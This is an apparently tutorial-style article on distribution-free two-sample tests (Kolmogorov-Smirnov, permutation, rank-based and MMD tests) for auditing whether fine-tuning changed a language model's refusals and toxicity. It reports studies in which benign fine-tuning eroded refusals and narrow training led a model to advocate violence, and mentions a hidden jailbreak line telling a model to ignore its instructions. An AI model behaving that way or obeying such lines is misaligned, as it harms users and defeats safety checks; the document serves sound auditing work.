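# Detecting a shift in a fine-tuned model's safety-relevant outputs with distribution-free two-sample tests

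## What is compared: prompts, sampled answers and safety scores

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two collections of data plausibly came from the same distribution. Deb and Sen (2019), in *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation*, mention uses in pharmaceutical studies, econometrics and remote sensing. A newer use is comparing language models. Suppose a team takes a model whose safety it has checked, trains it further, and wants to know whether the new model still responds to dangerous requests as the old one did. The two collections are then answers from the two models.

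This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. The developer takes a finished model, the *base model*, and a comparatively small set of prompts paired with desired answers, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more probable. In an audit, the base model has usually had plenty of safety training and refuses, for example, to explain how to build a bomb, although many researchers reserve the term for a model without any such training. The standard training objective includes only the new examples, so it has no term that preserves those refusals.

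Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then advocated human eradication and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, in reply to prompts unrelated to programming.

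The effect of fine-tuning on a model's safety is hard to predict from the training data alone. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used five benign datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Even runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. To find out how its own run affected safety, a team therefore has to compare the model's answers from before and after fine-tuning.

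### From a prompt to a score

Each data point starts with a prompt x, which the tester either chooses or draws at random from a pool with probability π(x). One prompt that Cao and colleagues used asks for instructions on how to rob a bank.

The model then produces an answer, y. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examines whether commercial services run the models they advertise. It uses P(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability under the model being tested. In a fine-tuning audit, P describes the base model and Q the fine-tuned one.

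The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, determines how much of that distribution the tester sees. At temperature 0, which Cao and colleagues used, the software always picks the most probable token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the bank-robbery prompt. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, its answer opened with a plan for the heist. After the same amount of training on mathematical word problems instead, it still refused.

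At higher temperatures, the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, and may refuse in some and comply in others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models and had another model label each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed across five random seeds for between 12% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions, repeated 20 times over a range of temperatures, got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones. A single answer to a prompt like that is weak evidence about either of the models being compared, so an audit collects several.

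The last component is the score, s, a number or label that a classifier or a judge (usually another language model with a grading rubric) assigns to a prompt and its answer. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, write the score as B(x, y), a value between 0 and 1. In their main experiments, B is the toxicity rating from Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5. Domingues and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100 and count a coherent answer below 30 as misaligned. Judges make mistakes. The form of the score also matters, because a refusal label has only two values, so thousands of answers share the same score, whereas a toxicity rating can take almost any value in its range.

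### The full null and the score null

A null hypothesis is the statement of "no difference" that a test may reject. An audit could use either of two null hypotheses, which are easy to confuse.

The *full null* concerns the answers themselves. It holds when

π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y.

Because π(x) appears on both sides, this equality means that the two models have the same distribution of answers on every prompt in the pool. Gao and colleagues test this hypothesis. It is strict, because a fine-tuned model violates it by wording its refusals differently, even if it refuses exactly as often as before.

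The *score null* concerns only the scores, taken over all prompts together. It holds if, for every value t, the answer to a prompt drawn from the pool is equally likely to score t or lower whichever model gives it. Richter and colleagues compare score distributions in this sense, although their test can also allow for a small difference.

If the full null holds and the same judge scores both models in the same way, the score null holds too. The converse fails, partly because a score discards most of what is in an answer, but also because pooling discards which prompt the answer belonged to. The second loss is the more treacherous. Suppose the pool has just two prompts, equally likely, and the score is whether the model refused:

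| Prompt | Base model refuses | Fine-tuned model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a nerve agent | 90% | 10% |
| How to stop a frozen computer program | 10% | 90% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

The fine-tuned model is worse because it provides the dangerous recipe and refuses to answer the harmless question. Yet the pooled scores have the same distribution for both models, half refusals and half not, so the score null is true. No test on the pooled scores can detect this change, however many answers are collected. A test that kept the two prompts separate would almost always detect it with ten answers to each.

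Cancellation close to this occurs in practice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it on benchmark questions. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Compression is not fine-tuning, and Singh points out that an exact tie arises by chance more easily on a set that small. But pooling can hide opposite changes in the same way after fine-tuning.

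Comparing averages is weaker still, since two quite different score distributions can share a mean. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows formally that a fine-tuned model can satisfy a limit on its average safety degradation and still get worse on a nontrivial fraction of safety prompts, because many easy prompts dilute the failures. Domingues and colleagues found fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers at nearly the same overall rate but misbehaved in quite different ways.

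The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, as usually applied to pooled scores, tests the score null. Tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can address the full null, because MMD is a distance between distributions that testers can compute from whole answers with their prompts attached.

### p-value, false positive rate and power

Each test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic T, which tends to be large when the samples differ. A simple example is the difference between the two samples' refusal rates. Two samples from the same model will also differ a little, so the tester needs to know how large T would be by chance alone.

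The p-value is the probability of getting a T at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this definition also requires every other assumption behind the calculation to be true. The tester chooses a cut-off α, usually 0.05, before looking at the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below α.

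We calculate a p-value by assuming that fine-tuning left the model unchanged, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1% chance that it did. A p-value of 0.40 means that data like these would not be unusual if the model were unchanged. They might not be unusual if the model had become somewhat more compliant either, so the result does not show that nothing changed.

Two long-run frequencies describe how good a test is. The *false positive rate* is the probability that the test reports a difference when the null is true, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. *Power* is the probability that the test reports a difference that exists. Power depends on the sample size and the particular difference, so a test that nearly always detects that a model has lost all its refusals may nearly always miss the loss of a few. Researchers estimate both frequencies by running the test many times. Richter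 and colleagues estimated the false positive rate by running their test on pairs of samples from one unchanged model and counting how often it reported a difference. Gao and colleagues estimated power by simulating their test 100 times against models they had deliberately altered.

### What "distribution-free" means

Computing a p-value requires the distribution of T under the null, which can depend on how the data are distributed. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a language model's toxicity scores. A distribution-free test keeps its false positive rate without such a formula, and there are two ways to achieve this.

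One way to make a test distribution-free is to choose a statistic whose behaviour under the null is the same for all continuous data. The KS test does this through ranks. When the scores from both models are sorted into a single list, the KS statistic depends only on the order in which the two models' scores appear. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every such order is equally likely, so the same table of thresholds works whatever that distribution is. Deb and Sen use "distribution-free" in this sense and give the two-sample KS test as an example. The argument needs continuous data because tied scores have no unique order, and refusal labels are nearly all tied. It also needs data with a natural order, which whole answers lack. By contrast, the MMD statistic's behaviour under the null can depend on the distribution of the data, according to *Power properties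 of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph* (2025).

The other way is to leave the statistic alone and get the threshold from the data by shuffling. A *permutation test* pools the answers, reassigns at random which model each one is credited to, and computes T again. After M such shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the observed T) / (1 + M).

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, p is 13/1000, or 0.013. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real arrangement among the possible ones and prevents p from being zero.

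Under the null hypothesis the answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The real assignment of answers to models is then equivalent to a random shuffle, so it falls among the most extreme 5% of shuffles at most 5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for any statistic and any sample size, and includes the KS statistic as an example. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) uses the same method for the MMD, whose exact threshold depends on the unknown P and Q.

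Neither route guarantees any power. The theorem about shuffling holds even for a statistic that always equals zero, for which p is always 1 and the test never rejects. Power can also be zero with a useful statistic if the samples are too small. Suppose the base model's answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for toxicity and the fine-tuned model's score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so that the two samples don't overlap at all. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and two of them, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped, give the largest possible KS statistic. The permutation p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With three answers from each model and a cut-off of 0.05, this test can never reject, however much the models differ, so its false positive rate and its power are both zero.

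### Fifty prompts, twenty answers each

A team with 50 harmful prompts might collect 20 answers to each prompt from the base model and 20 from the fine-tuned model, or 1,000 answers per model. It would use the same temperature, length limit and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) for both. The system prompt can shift a model's safety by itself, so Qi and colleagues also kept it constant. One judge would score all 2,000 answers. Changing one label would move a model's refusal rate on that prompt by 5 percentage points and its pooled refusal rate by 0.1 points. This collection is somewhat larger than Gao and colleagues needed for many of their tests, which used 25 prompts with about 10 answers each.

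The standard KS and MMD tests treat each model's 1,000 answers as independent draws from one distribution. But the team sampled 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The tests also assume that the reference distribution P is the same today as when the team collected its base answers, though the software that runs the model or the judge may have changed since then. Distribution-free tests still need both assumptions. Greenland and colleagues observe that "non-parametric" methods also depend on random sampling or randomization, and that one cannot tell from a very small p-value which of the assumptions behind it is false.

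## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and other rank tests on safety scores

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test turns each sample of scores into a curve and measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Statisticians call such a curve an *empirical distribution function*. For the base model it is

F(t) = the share of the base model's scores that are t or lower,

and G(t) is the same share for the fine-tuned model. Both curves start at 0, rise by 1/n at each of the n scores, and end at 1. The KS statistic is

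D = max |F(t) − G(t)| over all values of t.

If the scores are toxicity ratings, a D of 0.10 means that the largest gap between the two models in the share of answers at or below any given toxicity level is 10 percentage points.

Suppose a classifier scores five answers from the base model at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.30, and five from the fine-tuned model at 0.04, 0.21, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.70. At t = 0.11, four of the five base scores are at or below t, but only one of the five fine-tuned scores is, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other t gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6.

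### Why only the order of the scores matters

Sorting the ten scores and labeling each one B for the base model or F for the fine-tuned model gives B F B B B F B F F F. This string is enough to compute D. Going from left to right, each B adds 1/5 to a running total and each F subtracts 1/5, and D is the running total's greatest distance from zero. Replacing every toxicity score with its square root or logarithm would not change the string, so D would stay the same.

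If the score null is true and the scores are independent and continuous, all 252 possible arrangements of five Bs and five Fs are equally likely. In 90 of them, the running total gets at least 0.6 away from zero, so the p-value is 90/252, or 0.36. This calculation doesn't depend on how toxicity scores are distributed.

Counting arrangements one by one is impractical for hundreds of scores. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) instead treats each arrangement as a path on a grid that moves right for a score from one sample and up for a score from the other. A recurrence counts the paths that give a statistic smaller than the observed D, and the p-value is the remaining share of all paths.

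A simple formula holds for large samples. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2012), in *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, explain where it comes from using the one-sample version of the test, which compares data with a known distribution. They replace t by u, the fraction of the true distribution at or below t. The error of the empirical curve at u, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, behaves like a Brownian bridge, a continuous random walk that starts and ends at zero. Its covariance between two points u and v, with u the smaller, is u − uv, which does not depend on the original distribution.

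The gap between two empirical curves has the same limit once it is multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)), where n and m are the sample sizes. With n scores from each model the factor is √(n/2). A Brownian bridge stays within 1.358 of zero 95% of the time, so the test rejects at the 5% level when

D > 1.358 × √(2/n).

This threshold is 0.19 for 100 scores per model, 0.086 for 500 and 0.061 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many scores. When the p-value is small, it is close to 2·exp(−nD²). These figures apply to a single comparison, and a team that tests every checkpoint of a training run needs a stricter threshold.

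D does not show the direction of a shift, so a fine-tuned model that has become much less toxic can produce the same D as one that has become much more toxic. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, also returns the score at which the gap is largest and a sign showing which curve is higher there. An auditor should read both, but if the curves cross, the sign applies only at that score.

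### Ties

Refusal labels and grades from 1 to 5 produce many tied scores. If we code a refusal as 0 and compliance as 1, then F(0) is the base model's refusal rate, G(0) is the fine-tuned model's, and both curves equal 1 from t = 1 onwards. The curves can differ only between 0 and 1, so D is the absolute difference between the two refusal rates.

The threshold above is far too strict for this D. It allows for the largest gap that arises by chance across hundreds of possible positions, but with refusal labels there is only one position. Gaps that arise by chance at that position are also small if the model refuses nearly everything.

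Suppose the base model refuses 475 of 500 harmful requests (95%) and the fine-tuned model refuses 440 of 500 (88%). Compliance has more than doubled, from 5% to 12%. D is 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.086, and the large-sample formula gives a p-value of about 0.17. An ordinary test of two proportions starts from the pooled refusal rate, 915/1000, and computes

standard error = √(0.915 × 0.085 × 2/500) = 0.0176, and z = 0.07 / 0.0176 = 4.0.

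A z of 4.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00007. Only the threshold has changed, not the data or the difference between the models.

In this example the KS threshold lies almost five standard errors from zero, so the test's actual false positive rate is about one in a million instead of the intended 5%. Even with a refusal rate of 50%, where chance gaps between samples are largest, the false positive rate would be only about 0.7%.

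Ties never push the false positive rate above its nominal level, as long as the answers are independent. If we break all ties at random, the scores have a unique order, every order is equally likely under the null, and the usual threshold is valid. The D computed this way is at least as large as the original D, because it is the maximum over more positions, so the original D crosses the threshold no more often than it should. Ties do reduce power, which is more dangerous in a safety audit than extra false positives, because the audit can miss a real shift and report a reassuring p-value.

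The remedy is to keep D and find its threshold by permutation. Shuffling does not require continuous scores, so this version of the test also works for labels and grades, as *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) points out. In the refusal example, every shuffle deals out the same 915 refusals and 85 compliant answers in a new way:

| Method | Smallest difference in refusal rates that it rejects at 5% | p-value for 95% against 88% |
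|---|---|---|
| KS test with the threshold for continuous scores | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| Test of two proportions | 0.035 | 0.00007 |
| KS test with a permutation threshold | 0.038 | about 0.0001 |

With two labels, the permutation test has no real advantage over the test of proportions. It is more useful for scores between binary and continuous, such as five grades or a toxicity rating that is exactly zero for a large share of the answers. Dimitrova and colleagues also give a large-sample formula for tied data. The formula depends on how much of the data has each value, so the test is no longer distribution-free in the original sense. For two labels, it reduces to a normal distribution, which gives the test of proportions again. They also prove that, as the samples grow, the permutation threshold approaches the correct threshold for the ordinary test for any distribution, including those with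 jumps.

Standard software does not always correct for ties. According to its documentation, SciPy's two-sample KS function is meant for data from a continuous distribution, and no correction for ties is described. The equivalent function in the R programming language handles ties exactly, but according to The R Project, it does so by default only if the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, which with equal samples means fewer than 100 answers from each model. For larger samples, it uses the large-sample distribution unless the user requests simulation. A team with 500 refusal labels per model could therefore run either function with its default settings and miss a doubling of compliance.

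### Weak sensitivity in the tails

Another weakness of the KS test is that it is least sensitive to changes among very high scores. This affects continuous scores too, and permutation does not fix it. Most answers from a safety-trained model have low toxicity, and the answers that matter are the few with very high scores.

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud trace the problem to the variance of the Brownian bridge, u(1 − u), which is greatest in the middle of the distribution (u = 0.5) and falls to zero at both ends. The largest chance gap therefore usually occurs near the middle, and the threshold has to be high enough to allow for it. The test applies the same threshold in the tails, where a much smaller gap would already be unusual.

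With 500 answers per model again, suppose that 5 of the base model's answers and 30 of the fine-tuned model's score above 0.8 for toxicity, while the rest of the two distributions match as closely as possible. Highly toxic answers are now six times as common, but the largest gap between the curves is only 0.05, and the KS test gives a p-value of about 0.56. If the team had decided in advance to count answers above 0.8, a test of two proportions would have given z = 4.3.

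More generally, if fine-tuning changes only a fraction q of a model's answers, the true gap between the score distributions cannot exceed q, however bad those answers become. D measures how many answers moved past some score, regardless of how far they moved. For very rare harms, the main obstacle is the number of answers needed to detect the shift.

One response is to use a weighted statistic, which divides |F(t) − G(t)| by √(E(t)(1 − E(t))), where E is the empirical curve of both samples together, so that chance gaps have about the same size everywhere. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud calculate that its 5% threshold for the one-sample test is 3.44 standard errors for 1,000 data points and grows very slowly, to 3.65 for a million. Applying this threshold to the 1,000 scores in the example would lower the gap needed at a toxicity of 0.8 from 0.086 to roughly 0.040, and the test would detect the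 change. However, the test would be less sensitive in the middle of the distribution, where the gap needed would rise from 0.086 to roughly 0.109.

Dimitrova and colleagues' recurrence also computes exact p-values for weighted versions of the test. The tester sets the weighting by raising E(1 − E) to an exponent ν, where 0 gives the ordinary test and 1/2 gives the full correction just described. Values in between give a partial correction, and ν can also exceed 1/2. Dimitrova and colleagues cite a study of normally distributed samples in which statistical power was highest for ν between about 0.3 and 0.6. Toxicity scores are not normally distributed, so that range is only a starting point. The tester must fix ν before looking at the data.

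They also recommend the Kuiper test, which adds the largest gap between the curves in one direction to the largest gap in the other and is about equally sensitive over the whole range. Its advantage is greatest when the curves cross, for example if fine-tuning makes some answers blander and others more toxic. When nearly all scores move in the same direction, the second gap adds mostly noise. An auditor who mainly fears a small increase in very toxic answers will do better with a weighted test or a cut-off chosen in advance.

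### KS tests on text from OpenAI models

A KS test can use scores that don't come from a safety classifier. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used features of the text itself to find out whether the model behind a commercial service had changed. They had five OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets at temperature 1. Their main score was the text's perplexity under GPT-2, an older and smaller model. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text.

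The team first tested each of the five models against itself, comparing 11,000 texts with 11,000 others from the same model. D was between 0.008 and 0.015, below the threshold of 0.018, and the p-values were between 0.23 and 0.90. This is only weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a test that gave false alarms 20% of the time would still give none in five comparisons about one time in three. The test easily distinguished different models. The smallest D among the four pairs tested was 0.183, and D for text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was 0.365.

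A provider may switch models while the tester is collecting answers. Dima and colleagues simulated this by replacing part of the text from text-davinci-003 with text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and comparing mixtures with slightly different proportions. If a fraction δ of one sample switches from the old model to the new, its curve moves by δ times the gap between the two models' curves, so D should be about δ × 0.365. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the threshold for D is 0.013.

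| Share of text from the newer model in the two samples | Expected D | Observed D | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.018 | 0.020 | below 0.001 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 95% and 99% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 99% and 100% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.995 |

The test did not detect a replacement of 1%, but it did detect steps of 4 or 5 percentage points. Likewise, if a fine-tuned model differs from the base model on only a small share of prompts, even a large change on those prompts shifts the overall score distribution only in proportion to their share.

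However, these p-values can't be trusted as probabilities. The KS test assumes that the two samples are independent, but each model wrote only 22,000 texts in total, so the samples in each row share most of their texts. This overlap explains the p-value of 1.000, since two independent samples of this size would almost always differ by more than 0.003, even if one unchanged model had written both. The overlap also removes most of the random variation, which is why the observed values of D follow the expected ones so closely. With fresh samples, the test would detect a 4-point step in some runs and miss it in others.

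The choice of score mattered as much as the sample size. With 22,000 texts, tests on word count detected every 3-point step and 84% of the 2-point steps. Tests on a standard readability index detected no steps, even at 10 points. Tests on a numerical representation of each text's meaning, reduced to one dimension, detected 10-point steps but no 5-point ones. Separate KS tests on every feature, with the 5% level divided by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction), detected all 3-point steps, so a tester who does not know the best feature in advance need not lose much sensitivity. However, a shift in word count shows only that the model has changed, not whether its outputs are more or less harmful.

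Dima and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a model's instructions but not its weights. They had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews, and scored the reviews' sentiment from −1 to 1. One set used the original system prompt. For the other two, they added a line that told the model to ignore what followed and then described it as either the saddest or the happiest model ever. The KS test gave p-values of around 10⁻²⁵ for both additions against the original prompt, although the reviews looked normal to a reader. Both additions lowered the average sentiment, from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy one, so nobody could have inferred from the direction of the shift which line had been added.

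### Ranking each answer against answers to the same prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the losses from pooling by comparing each answer only with answers to the same prompt. The test is designed for customers who suspect that a provider has secretly substituted another model, so it needs few answers from the model under test and many from a trusted copy. In a fine-tuning audit, the base model is the trusted copy. The test has five steps.

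1. Choose n prompts. The experiments used 100 at a time from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Get one answer to each prompt from the model under test and m answers from the reference model. In the experiments m was 100, the temperature 0.5 and the maximum length 30 tokens.
3. Give every answer a *log-rank* score. At each position in the answer, list all possible next tokens by their probability under the reference model and find the place of the token that actually appears. Take the logarithm of that place, and average over the answer. If the tokens of a four-token answer came 1st, 1st, 3rd and 1st, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4 = 0.27. A high score means that the wording is unusual for the reference model.
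4. Find where the tested answer falls among the reference answers to its own prompt. Its randomised rank is r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of equal ones)/m, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If 40 of the 100 reference answers score lower, 10 score the same and U is 0.3, then r = 0.43.
5. Test whether the n ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the tested answer is equally likely to have any rank among the reference answers, whatever the prompt. Ranks from different prompts then have the same distribution, so the tester can combine them. The random number U breaks ties, which would otherwise concentrate ranks at a few values.

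The last step uses the Cramér-von Mises test. With the ranks sorted from r₁ (the lowest) to rₙ, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)², summed over i = 1 to n.

The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th of n evenly spaced ranks would fall. KS uses only the largest gap, whereas this statistic sums the squared differences across the whole range, so it can detect a small but persistent shift.

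Zhu and colleagues compared five possible scores, including log-rank and the answer's log-probability, in 500 trials per comparison. They chose log-rank because it best separated the original models from altered ones.

### How it compares with KS and MMD

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with a KS test on the same log-rank scores, pooled over prompts, and with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, which compares whole answers. The MMD test used ten answers to each of ten prompts, so all three tests used 100 answers from the model under test. The researchers drew a fraction q of these answers from an altered model, estimated power from 500 trials at each q, and reported the area under the curve of power against q. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of q would have an area of 0.05. A valid test cannot have an area of 1, because its power must fall to 5% or less as q approaches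 zero.

The fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained for five passes on 500 examples from either Alpaca, a dataset of benign instructions, or BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. The rank-based test had a larger area than both alternatives for each model and dataset. It detected the change within the first pass, and all three tests improved as training went on. It reacted to both the benign and the harmful data, as it should, because it tests for any change.

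The results for other alterations show how the gap between the tests depends on the size of the change:

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Mistral (three prompts) | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 | 0.872–0.873 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Gemma (three prompts) | 0.858–0.893 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.871 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Llama | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
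| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Mistral | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, Gemma | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits, Gemma | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

A jailbreak prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety training, changes the answers so much that the KS test does nearly as well as the rank-based one. The KS test falls behind for subtler changes, and none of the tests can detect the 8-bit version of Gemma. For fine-tuning, the area is only a rough guide. A team that audits its own model knows that all the answers come from it, so the team needs to know the power at q = 1, which the area averages with much harder cases.

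The comparison also favours the rank-based test in one respect. It and the KS test used 10,000 answers from the reference model in every trial. That is reasonable for a customer who pays for each answer from the suspect service but runs the reference model itself. The experiment did not measure how the tests compare for an equal total number of answers, which would matter to a team that pays the same for answers from both models.

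The same-model results explain part of the KS test's weakness. When Zhu and colleagues ran identical models on two kinds of graphics processor, the KS test reported a difference in 0% to 0.4% of trials, far below the permitted 5%. Both samples came from the same 100 prompts, so the variation between prompts largely cancelled. The standard threshold still allowed for that variation, which made the test much too cautious. Shuffling answers only within each prompt would have given a more accurate threshold.

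The rank-based test reported a difference in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials and MMD in 8.4% to 14.2%. Some of these rates are too far above 5% to be due to chance in 500 trials. Different processors can produce slightly different probabilities, so some of the rejections may reflect real but trivial differences. Even so, a tester should check the false positive rate on the same hardware rather than assume it is exactly 5%.

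MMD was also more easily misled by formatting. One commercial service left out the space at the start of every answer from Mistral. MMD, which compared the answers character by character, reported a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test reported one in 19% of trials. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD rate fell to 21%.

### What the ranks leave out

Log-rank requires the reference model's probability for every possible token at every position, in both its own answers and the fine-tuned model's. A team can get these probabilities when it fine-tunes an open-weight model, but usually not when it fine-tunes through a company's API, because such services return at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens.

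With a finite number of reference answers, the ranks are also only approximately uniform, even if nothing has changed. With 100 reference answers and no ties, r takes each of the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 with probability 1/101, so the discrepancy is negligible. It matters with ten reference answers, because 0 and 1 each have a probability of about 9%. Counting the tested answer as one of the tied answers and dividing by m + 1 removes the discrepancy for any m.

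More importantly for an audit, log-rank measures how unusual an answer's wording is, not how harmful it is. The experiments also scored only the first 30 tokens of answers to mostly everyday requests. But the ranking step works with any score, so a team could rank toxicity ratings or refusal labels the same way, without token probabilities, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

In the example of the nerve agent and the frozen program, the fine-tuned model swapped the two prompts' refusal rates of 90% and 10%. Pooled scores missed this change, but ranking the refusal labels would expose it. With refusals coded as 0 and compliance as 1, about 91% of the ranks would fall in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, compared with 20% for an unchanged model. However, the last step still pools the ranks, so opposite shifts on different prompts can cancel. For example, if the base model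 refuses each of two prompts half the time, and the fine-tuned model always refuses the first and never the second, the first prompt's ranks fill the lower half of the range evenly and the second prompt's ranks fill the upper half. The pooled ranks are then uniform, and the test rejects no more often than it would for an unchanged model.

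## The maximum mean discrepancy test on whole answers

A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole answers as well as scores. It can also square the difference on each prompt before adding up the results, so that opposite shifts on different prompts cannot cancel. The test uses a *kernel*, a function k that takes two answers and returns a number for how similar they are. The tester uses the kernel to check whether answers from the same model resemble each other more than answers from different models do.

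### From similarities to a distance

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, put this question into a formula. Draw two answers, a and a′, independently from the base model and two more, b and b′, from the fine-tuned model. Then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws. The first two terms measure similarity within each model, and the third measures similarity between them. If the models are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

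The simplest kernel is *exact match*, which equals 1 if the two items are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose we apply it to refusal labels on a single prompt, which the base model refuses with probability p and the fine-tuned model with probability q. Two base labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)², two fine-tuned labels with probability q² + (1 − q)², and one of each with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Putting these into the formula gives

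MMD² = 2(p − q)².

If the base model refuses 95% of the time and the fine-tuned model 85%, the probability that two answers match is 0.905 within the base model, 0.745 within the fine-tuned model and 0.815 between the two, so MMD² is 0.905 + 0.745 − 1.630 = 0.02. A base answer and a fine-tuned answer match more often than two fine-tuned answers do, because the fine-tuned model's answers vary more. MMD² is still positive because 0.815 is lower than the average of the two within-model probabilities, 0.825.

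In practice the tester has n answers from each model, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, and replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

T = Σ k(aᵢ, aⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) + Σ k(bᵢ, bⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)/n².

The first two sums leave out i = j because every answer is perfectly similar to itself, and counting those pairs would make the models look further apart than they are. Without them, T is unbiased, meaning it equals the true MMD² on average, but it can be negative in a particular sample. If the base model refuses in all five of its answers and the fine-tuned model in three of five, T is 1 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.2. If both models refuse in four of five, T is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.36 = −0.16.

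The name comes from an equivalent definition. For a function that assigns a number to each answer, we can compare its means for the two models. MMD is the largest difference between these means that any function in a certain class can produce, and the kernel determines the class. Gretton and colleagues note that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance belongs to the same family. Its functions equal 1 up to some score t and 0 above it.

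The function that produces the largest gap, called the *witness function*, is proportional to an answer's average similarity to the base answers minus its average similarity to the fine-tuned ones. After a rejection, an auditor can sort the answers by this difference and read those at the two ends, which are the most typical of one model relative to the other.

Papers differ on whether "MMD" means the distance or its square. Gao and colleagues use it for the square, and the values below are also squared distances unless noted otherwise.

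### Keeping the prompts apart

Answers to different prompts, such as one about nerve agents and one about frozen computers, differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues therefore set the similarity of two answers to zero when their prompts differ, and compute it with an ordinary kernel on the text when the prompts match.

This makes the joint MMD a sum of separate comparisons, one for each prompt. With m equally likely prompts, two independent draws share a prompt with probability 1/m, so

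joint MMD² = (average of the per-prompt MMD²) / m.

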